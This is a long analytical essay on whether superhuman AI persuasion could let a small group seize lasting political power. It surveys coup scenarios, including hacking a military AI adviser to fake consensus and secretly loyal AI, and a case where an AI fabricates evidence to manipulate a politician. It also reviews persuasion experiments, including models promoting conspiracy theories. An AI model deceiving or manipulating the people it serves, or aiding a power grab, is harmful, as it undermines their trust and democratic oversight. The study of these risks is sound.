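# Could superhuman AI persuasion let a small group seize lasting political dominance?

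## How persuasion could help a small group take power

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change people's beliefs or actions more effectively than the best human persuaders can. Some researchers expect future AI systems to have it. It is much weaker than mind control, since a system could surpass every human persuader and still fail to persuade most of the people it talked to. The fear is that a small group (one person or a few, such as a head of state and close aides or the leaders of an AI company) could get sole use of such a system and use it to gain lasting dominance. Lasting dominance means control of a state that elections, courts, rivals and protest can no longer end.

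For AI persuasion to give a small group lasting power, four conditions must hold. There must be a route from changed minds to political power, the AI must be able to change individual minds, enough of the people who matter must see its message and attend to it, and the result must last. These conditions depend on one another. For example, a plot that depends on persuading forty generals needs far less reach than one that depends on persuading forty million voters. It therefore makes sense to start with the routes.

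### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world, including social manipulation, hacking and strategizing. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists escaping human control and winning support among the possible uses of social manipulation. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, which is a much higher bar than beating the best human persuader.

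Bostrom's related term, decisive strategic advantage, means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In a discussion of the term in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reader suggested that the United States had come close to such a lead when it alone had atomic bombs. Grace found this plausible for the country as a whole but thought that any small group inside it would have struggled to dominate the world that way. The same point applies to AI, because leaders control a state's power only as long as a great many other people obey them.

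In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considered a more modest technology, software that finds the arguments for a given conclusion that would most convince a given audience. He labelled the piece speculation. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, so that public reasoning would get worse, but not massively.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a bolder prediction in October 2023. He said that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this might have "some very strange outcomes", as Michael Lee reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023). If he is right about the order, people will still do most of the work and all of the voting when superhuman persuasion arrives. But he could be wrong. Persuading others has probably helped humans survive and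 reproduce for a very long time, so evolution may have honed this skill in a way it never honed mathematics, and AI may find it harder to surpass humans at it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about a deliberate takeover.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists persuasion and manipulation among the tasks that give significant power to whoever can do them at an advanced level. The report is about AI that seeks power for itself because its objectives are flawed, and Carlsmith says he focuses less than some other writers on one actor coming to dominate the world. He does allow for a "concentrated take-off", in which one actor or group ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else, and he imagines an AI gaining influence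 by backing particular parties or dictators. He also argues by analogy that if very intelligent helpers could win senate races, some candidates would use them and those who refused would lose, though this example involves many competing users rather than a monopoly. Two of his cautions also apply to human groups trying to take power: getting and keeping power is "non-trivial" even for a very capable system, and a system that outdoes the best individual may not outdo the best organisation with good technology.

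### Winning the public

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, deals mainly with human plotters. The authors consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, which they say is well beyond the systems of 2025. They name three things that would make a coup more likely. Institutions might replace their staff with AI that obeys a single leader. Someone might build secretly loyal AI that appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

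The scenario that relies most on persuasion is an executive coup, in which a sitting head of state removes the checks on the office. In the Forethought version, the leader cites national security to bring all advanced AI development under a new agency, and gets sole use of a huge AI workforce skilled in political strategy, persuasion and law. The leader's party then wins landslides with finely tuned messages and targeted campaigns. The AI also helps the leader watch the population, take selected opponents to court and stage a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure. The leader blames a foreign power for the attack and claims emergency powers. Eventually the leader has so much influence over public opinion, and faces so few working checks, that he or she can dissolve the legislature and install a replacement without meaningful opposition.

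Persuasion plays a large part in this story, but the protagonist already runs the state, and surveillance, lawsuits and a fake attack remove opponents whom no message would have won over. The story also assumes the landslides. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that mass persuasion works well enough to produce them, whoever attempts it.

The scenario also requires exclusive access, because rival parties with equally good AI could answer the campaign. Forethought gives several reasons to expect access to narrow. Rising costs shut out smaller developers, and governments may merge projects for security. Once AI can do AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Inside the leading project, fewer staff would need access to the best models, while a chief executive or head of state could demand unmonitored access. A monopoly is not certain, but a leader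 could gain one in these ways without first announcing a plan to seize power.

Real executive coups tend to be slow and messy. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example of a healthy democracy turning authoritarian this way, and he recalls that opponents even jailed the head of state for a while. He sees two main ways AI would make such a coup more plausible: it could give one side an advantage in political manoeuvring, and it could replace the people whose help the leader would otherwise need. The manoeuvring takes both persuasion and strategic planning. Davidson expects AI to become good at planning later than at persuasion, because training data is full of conversations that show what persuades people but contains far less direct feedback on how a plan plays out in a complicated political system.

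### Winning a few insiders

Plotters might not need to win over the public. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a problem of shared expectations. Even if most officers dislike the government, each may still defend it because they expect the others to arrest anyone who rebels. If they all come to believe that the coup has already won, the same caution leads them to support the new rulers. Both situations are stable, and the plotters' task is to move the army from the first to the second. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce, without exaggerating too much, that the senior generals are with them. They also gather the commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed. If no one objects, each commander can take the others' silence as agreement.

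A minority can take power if the majority can't coordinate against it. Davidson imagines a plotter with a tenth of the army who storms the key buildings and threatens the commanders into silence. Most of the other soldiers may prefer the old government, but if they can't find out that their comrades feel the same, none of them wants to be the first to resist.

Coup plotters could use an AI adviser instead of a radio station to announce that they have won. In Forethought's military scenario, several companies supply such advisers, but most personnel use the best one. During a crisis with a foreign adversary, some senior officials decide that the civilian government is endangering the country. A few of them have clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools. They break into the advice system and have it tell everyone in the military, at the same moment, that the coup has broad support and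 has already succeeded. They then occupy the main government buildings without serious opposition from the military.

The officers have to believe only one plausible falsehood about their colleagues, from a source they already trust, for perhaps a day. The plotters need to control that source, but the AI does not have to argue better than a human. The plan is fragile because officers who use different advisers, or who phone each other, could find out that the consensus doesn't exist.

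A slower version targets civilian officials. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay mainly about AI that pursues its own aims or carries a hidden loyalty planted by an outsider, describes a scenario in which an AI tries to turn a busy politician against a longtime adviser. The AI has earned the politician's trust by being right. The state once paid $40 million for emergency repairs after the politician ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. Now the AI warns that the adviser is disloyal. Over a month, the apparent evidence grows to include a think-tank report that the AI fabricated, a flood of constituent emails of which only some are real, and the chief of staff's observation that the adviser has been absent. When the politician asks for arguments in the adviser's defense, the AI gives weak ones.

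The claim in the essay is limited. Such an AI could get most people to do something slightly outside the normal range, like dropping a trusted colleague, and could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The essay also answers three objections:

- Governments may adopt AI too slowly for this to matter. The reply is that adoption is already well under way, and the example is the US defense secretary's announcement in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would run inside the Pentagon's network.
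- People resist beliefs that it doesn't pay them to hold. But believing a very competent adviser usually does pay, and officials who stop to check everything will fall behind those who don't.
- Somebody will expose the lie. Perhaps, but the AI also filters and summarises what the politician reads, and people have often kept false beliefs while others tried to correct them.

The third reply is the weakest. The essay concedes that a rival AI the politician trusts equally might help by exposing the lie, but doubts that the rival would be willing or well placed to do so. The whole argument also rests on an invented story. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure average changes in opinion, which do not show that an AI could get one particular person to do one particular thing, as this plot requires. The story applies to a small group only if the group controls the adviser.

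### Replacing the people who would need persuading

Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's most distinctive claim is that advanced AI could end this dependence. If robots can do the work of soldiers and software can do the work of civil servants, a leader who controls all of these systems no longer needs to persuade people to do that work.

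In Davidson's example, tension with China rises, the military rushes to deploy autonomous weapons, and the American president insists that they follow the commander-in-chief, as weapons always have. Critics point out that this would make a coup easy, but the president has supporters and a record of punishing opponents, and gets the policy through. The president can then ignore one check on presidential power after another, because the robots will clear the streets if people protest. Davidson told AXRP that it might be enough for a tenth of the robots to be loyal, provided that the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

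Other takeover scenarios rely even less on persuasion. The head of an AI company could plant secret loyalties in AI systems that later design the army's robots. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over robots already in service, and one with automated factories could quietly build its own. All of these scenarios require machines much more capable than those of 2025, and most also require a military that widely uses such machines.

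Davidson thinks that loyal AI across the government and military could by itself be enough for a small group to take power. He called it "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access to a brilliant AI would be enough without those loyal systems, and said the obvious use of such an AI would be to get them installed. On this view, persuasion is a supporting tool. It helps persuade a reluctant legislature to accept the robots, and it keeps the leader looking legitimate afterwards, so that force is rarely necessary. Persuasion could be decisive only if AI can already persuade very well but cannot yet replace soldiers and officials. Altman's prediction implies roughly this situation, and nobody knows how long it would last.

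### Would a slight edge be enough?

People who write about AI risk disagree about what an only somewhat superhuman persuader could achieve in that situation. Sceptics compare power to an efficient market. They argue that many clever people already want power, so most of the easy ways to get it are already taken. When someone finds a new one, others notice and copy it or push back, whereas a flaw in software remains until somebody patches it.

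The usual argument is that Bonaparte, Lenin and Hitler took over states with human abilities alone, so an AI could presumably help someone do it again. As sceptics point out, these men needed a war or a collapse to succeed. But Lenin failed for years before his chance came, and an AI could also wait, or it could back many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who make progress.

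These leaders prove that unusually gifted people can take over a state, but we can't infer how often such attempts succeed because nobody lists the equally gifted people who failed. Backing many candidates improves the odds, but it is especially risky for a small group because any recruit might reveal the plan, and one who wins a state has little reason to keep taking orders. Rivals with similar AI would further reduce the group's advantage, so the argument also assumes that the group has exclusive access.

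Pushback can also come after a takeover has succeeded. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers were part of that society, and the country could not function without everyone else's cooperation. He expects very powerful AI to weaken this check, because a ruler could use it to replace the people who stopped cooperating.

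## How well AI persuades one person at a time

Every route to power that relies on persuasion needs an AI that can change what a particular person thinks or does. Researchers test this with controlled experiments. A participant reads a policy statement, such as "the minimum wage should rise", and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. They then have a text conversation with an AI that is randomly assigned either to argue for the statement or, as a control, to chat about something unrelated. Afterwards, the participant rates the statement again.

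The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their starting ratings. Studies need a control group because ratings drift a little whenever people answer the same question twice. An effect of 10 percentage points means that the average rating ended up 10 points higher than it otherwise would have, not that a tenth of the participants changed sides. Many small shifts or a few large ones could produce the same average.

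### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. Its four experiments compared leading AI models with humans who had good reason to try hard, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three used ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

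The human persuaders came from four groups. The first two were 132 ordinary online workers and 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The third was 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performer in each group except the ordinary workers won £1,000.

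| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill clearly matters, since the debaters shifted people's views nearly twice as far as the ordinary workers did. But the AI beat every human group, and no individual persuader seems to have matched it. The best one in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's. Among people who had at first opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

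The researchers then tried to help the humans catch up. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They came back writing longer messages with about half as many factual claims again. Their effect rose by only one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1. (In the first experiment taken alone, its lead over the debaters had been 6.0. The table uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

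The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. That seems right. The AI's effect was about three times the canvassers', but this ratio is also uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

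In this format, the AI meets the definition of superhuman persuasion, at least compared with the humans tested. But persuasion also includes diplomacy, television appearances and building relationships over years. Linch places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional overall, partly because its visible effects in the world look much smaller than its laboratory results.

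### Speed, volume and accuracy

In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI answered in under a second with 294 words. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AIs wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep their messages as short as a debater's. With these limits, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0.

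The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to its making more checkable claims. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for it, the AI had no detectable advantage. Nobody knows why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument the person cares about, or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

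The slowdown is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers assigned it at random. But it changed speed, length and the number of claims at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the claims. The chat software may also have exaggerated the AI's natural advantage, since the humans could neither paste in prepared text nor type while they waited for a reply.

The volume of facts AI supplies probably explains much of its lead over humans, but adding facts does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so. GPT-5's effect on the share of people taking its side fell from about 20 percentage points to 11. In an exploratory analysis of the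 conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear link with attitude change, but urging the person to do something had a strong link.

AI may have a further advantage when people know they are talking to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine, and they were more persuaded themselves.

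*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before the conversation gave some protection. A group that wanted to manipulate people would therefore have a reason to hide its purpose.

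A small group using AI to persuade people would have less reason to worry about getting the facts right. In a contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion. Participants also seemed unable to tell the difference. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether participants felt their partner had lied.

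### What makes one model more persuasive than another

If bigger models were much more persuasive, whoever owned the biggest one would have a large advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training adds about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same size but different post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a finished product) differed by 3.5 points.

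The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points, on average, to models that large companies had already refined. The effect also depended on the model's instructions. It was 10.6 points for a model told to use facts and evidence, and 8.3 for one told simply to be as persuasive as it could.

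Personalisation did surprisingly little, despite widespread fear of microtargeting, in which a campaign tailors its message to what it knows about each person. The researchers gave the AI each participant's initial opinion and the reasons behind it, and in some versions added nine facts such as age and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no version added more than one point. But Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, point to earlier work in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile did significantly better than generic ones, and suggest that different definitions of personalisation may explain some of the conflict. Both kinds of test also used little data about each person compared with what an AI adviser could learn about an official over years of daily work.

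The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, by their estimate. But the falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

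### Planting false beliefs

A group trying to seize power may need people to believe a specific falsehood. In an encouraging early result, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. Linch notes that the reduction was still there two months later.

The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI that was allowed to lie then argued either for or against it. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive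 as that version in both directions.

Some of the other results favour the truth. When the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, 16% of people moved 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it promoted one. Telling the AI to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief to about 4.6 points, though it could still mislead by picking true facts and leaving out the context. In a later study, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies and argued against them, while Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Being talked into a theory had little effect on which social media posts people said they would share.

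When a second AI conversation immediately rebutted the false claims, belief in them fell below its starting level. Such corrections help against a lie that people have to believe for months, but they would be less useful against the military plot in which officers need to believe for about a day that a coup has already succeeded. A source the officers trusted would have to correct the lie before they decided what to do.

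### From opinions to actions

Elections are decided by choices between candidates, which are harder to shift than views on an obscure policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections. The conversations shifted candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do, even though, as Nature Asia reports, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

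Chen and colleagues directly compared AI persuasion with advertising. Talking to an AI raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 points for a human advocate's video. The video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, though, so people spent much more time with the AI.

People's stated beliefs are a poor guide to what they will do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it increased signing. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to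 change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points.

An exploratory analysis suggests this is because the extra signatures came mostly from people who had already supported the petition, while the changes of opinion came mostly from people who hadn't. If that result holds up, an AI would be good at getting a leader's supporters to act. That could matter a great deal in a close election or a street confrontation, but it is a different skill from getting opponents to help.

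Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments also measured actions. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. They compared it with cards that argued for the same side. On public policy, the AI did better than the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to agree to sign a petition, but not at getting them to donate. It did much worse on health, where the cards worked better in one comparison. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so British and American findings may not hold everywhere.

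Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. On public policy, these versions used such tactics in 30.3% of their replies, compared with 8.8% for versions with the same goal but no such instructions. The extra manipulation made no significant difference to what people believed or did about policy, though it had some effect on beliefs about investments and health.

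### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their contest between AI and human experts, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the same issues again, a median of ten months later. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They also found no lasting effect on donations after four and a half months. They had preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up, so the follow-up deserves slightly less weight.

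Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36–42% remained after one month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month. These studies used different models and topics, so their results can't be combined into a single decay curve, but they are consistent with an effect that fades quickly at first and then leaves a small remainder. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could still have most of its effect on election day. Keeping a population persuaded for years would presumably take many conversations, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off.

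### Paid volunteers, strangers and small stakes

Nearly all of these participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to hold a conversation, and people who would avoid one may respond differently. University of Zurich researchers covertly tested AI persuasion on people who had not volunteered, using AI accounts to join debates on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. Linch reports that the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The test seriously breached research ethics because the researchers deceived people without their consent, and the AI posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others.

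The experiments also took place almost entirely in text, where an AI's speed matters most, since nobody can speak 294 words in a second. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an AI about feminism. The AI flattered nearly everyone, and the flattery changed how the conversation felt but was not linked to any change of opinion. Testing AI directly against expert humans in speech would show how much of the AI's lead remains.

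All the persuaders in the contest with human experts were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, a party leader or a commanding officer has trust that no debater could build in 14 minutes, so the AI may not be more persuasive than they are. But an AI that has given someone good advice for years may have earned similar trust, and these experiments can't show how persuasive it would be.

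The stakes were also low. Participants risked less than a pound or signed a petition. A soldier who joins a coup risks prison or death, and no ethical experiment could measure how far a conversation would move someone towards taking that risk.

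## From single conversations to a whole electorate

To win a national election through AI persuasion, a small group would have to get millions of people to listen to its AI without paying them for their time. The best-known argument that mass persuasion mostly fails comes from Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He explained it at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

### Why people are hard to fool

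Mercier argues from evolution that communication survives only if both the sender and the receiver benefit from it on average. If listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, just as animals that live in dark caves can lose their sight. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to help them find something. Humans take in far more information from one another, and Mercier thinks we can do so safely because we are good at checking it.

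He calls these checks open vigilance. People compare what they hear with what they already believe and, by default, reject claims that clash with it. A good argument can overcome this resistance, and so can a source that seems well informed and has no reason to mislead. People who are tired or distracted tend to keep their existing beliefs rather than believe whatever they hear.

Advertising and propaganda rarely get past these checks. Viewers suspect that the sender wants something from them, know little about its competence and have no time to hear a proper argument, so they accept mainly messages that fit what they already think. Mercier adds that many false beliefs barely affect behaviour. People who say that the CIA organised the September 11 attacks don't seem afraid that the CIA will kill them for saying so. A belief like this might change a vote, which has almost no personal consequences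 for the voter, but it probably wouldn't make an officer join a coup.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that these checks evolved in a very different world, and that professional persuaders may now defeat them the way snack foods defeat our instincts about diet. Mercier replied that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. But a daily error of that size is enough to make people overweight, and a small, steady bias in what people hear might add up too, so the comparison partly supports Wiblin.

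### Does the theory fit AI?

Unlike an advertisement, an AI in a long conversation has time to make its case and answer objections. Mercier says that strong enough arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind. In experiments with logic puzzles, people readily give up a confident wrong answer once someone shows them why it is wrong. His theory therefore fits the findings that AI persuades largely by supplying checkable claims and that people resist more when they know the AI is trying to persuade them.

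It fits less well with people's failure to notice when those claims are false. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news and tend to be too sceptical of true news. The difference may be that a fake news story often contradicts something the reader knows, whereas an invented statistic about an obscure policy does not, and an AI can produce dozens of those statistics in a few minutes.

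One possible answer, from Mercier, is that people check a belief less carefully when it has few consequences for them. If he is right, they would check more carefully when an AI urged them to risk their job or savings.

### What real campaigns achieve

Political scientists can measure how well a campaign persuades by choosing at random which voters it contacts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier American studies, most of them randomised, with nine new ones. In the earlier studies, contact during the last two months before a general election changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The plausible range was −0.29 to 0.55 points, so the true effect could well be zero.

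Most of the new studies tested face-to-face conversations in which canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it. The canvassers were capable, since the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia primary. But their experiments in the last two months of the 2016 campaign found no effect on average, even though the canvassers tailored each conversation to the voter.

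Kalla and Broockman offer two explanations. By the end of a campaign, voters have already heard nearly all the information they care to remember, and the party label outweighs most of the remaining information. Persuasion can work earlier in the year, but the effect fades before election day.

Campaigns persuade more effectively when voters have no party label to guide them. In ballot measures, campaign contact moved the vote by 3.2 points on average, and primaries also seem more open to persuasion. This matters because a leader who wants to loosen constitutional limits may hold a referendum to do it. Countries with weaker party loyalties than the United States might also be easier to persuade.

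Even if the average effect is small, a few messages could work very well on the right audience. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), looked for such messages during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed some members of a representative sample a campaign advertisement and others a car insurance advertisement. Across 59 experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people, a campaign advertisement improved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, on average. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

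The effects were similarly small for attacks and positive messages, for Democrats and Republicans, and in safe and contested states. Using AI to match messages to voters might therefore add little persuasive effect, at least for short advertisements.

Conversations with AI look more persuasive than this. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the 2024 American election experiment, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. But the experiment measured this shift on a rating scale, among people who had agreed to talk.

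### The price of attention

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect was only about one and a half times that of the elite debaters, so a debater with twice the audience would have changed more minds.

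*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of reaching people with chatbots. Its two survey experiments, with 10,417 participants, found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation, and recruiting from a paid survey panel lowered it to $2.39.

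If one conversation in 20 produces a vote, those prices imply $48–74 per vote, compared with the researchers' estimate of $100 for video advertising. AI's apparent cost advantage depends heavily on their assumptions that chatbots would work as well in the real world as in the survey, while advertisements would keep only 1% of their survey effect. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate of 14% would bring the cost of advertising down to about $7 per vote.

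More persuasive models would narrow this gap but might not close it. In the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI moved opinion on the minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advertisement. But if a chatbot were twice as persuasive as the cost study assumed, each vote would still cost $24–37.

Scale is a further problem. The survey panel had only about 110,000 active American users, enough to gain roughly 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the $1 offer, and 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the offer reached 130 million American adults, half the country's total, and the same share responded, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. That could decide a close election, but it is a small gain for reaching so many people.

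### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these limits combine:

Votes changed = voters × reach × share converted × retention

Reach is the share of voters who encounter the message and attend to it, and retention is the share of the initial effect that remains on election day. For illustration, suppose a country has 20 million voters and a conversation converts 5% of the people it reaches. The table's 15% retention is close to the share that remained after ten months in the contest with human experts, and 100% represents a conversation just before the vote.

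| Reach | Retention | Votes changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 15% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 15% | 75,000 |
| 2% | 100% | 20,000 |
| 50% | 100% | 500,000 |

The number of people reached determines whether persuasion has a negligible effect or could swing a close election. If all 500,000 people in the last row switched from one candidate to the other, an even race would become a five-point lead.

A landslide is much harder. To turn an even race into a 60–40 victory, two million people would have to switch. If the campaign reached half the electorate and retention were 15%, only 1.5 million people would still be persuaded on election day, even if every conversation succeeded. With full retention, the campaign would have to persuade a fifth of the people it reached. An executive coup that depends on repeated landslides would therefore require far more persuasion than one that depends on winning a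 single tight race.

A rival with an equally good AI could undo much of the gain. If the rival reaches 40% of voters while the group reaches 50%, both with 15% retention, the rival wins back 60,000 votes and the group's advantage shrinks from 75,000 to 15,000.

Repeated conversations could increase the effect. If the AI talks to the same people every month, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next, the share converted rises from 5% and levels off at about 8.3%. If the AI talks to them so often that 90% survives between conversations, the same arithmetic gives 50%. The real figure would probably be much lower, because the easiest people to persuade switch first and the AI uses its best arguments early.

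Baum, Berinsky and colleagues note in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that researchers have generally accepted that the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media accumulate. But Simon and Altay describe an online advertising trial that gives little support to the idea that repetition alone is powerful. It showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. An AI might do better than repeated advertisements if it remembers each conversation and answers each new doubt.

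### What could supply the reach

The most obvious source of attention is an assistant that people already use. The cost study cites an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. The owner of such an assistant would not have to buy attention and might already have its users' trust. Someone who secretly controlled it could slant its answers to political questions.

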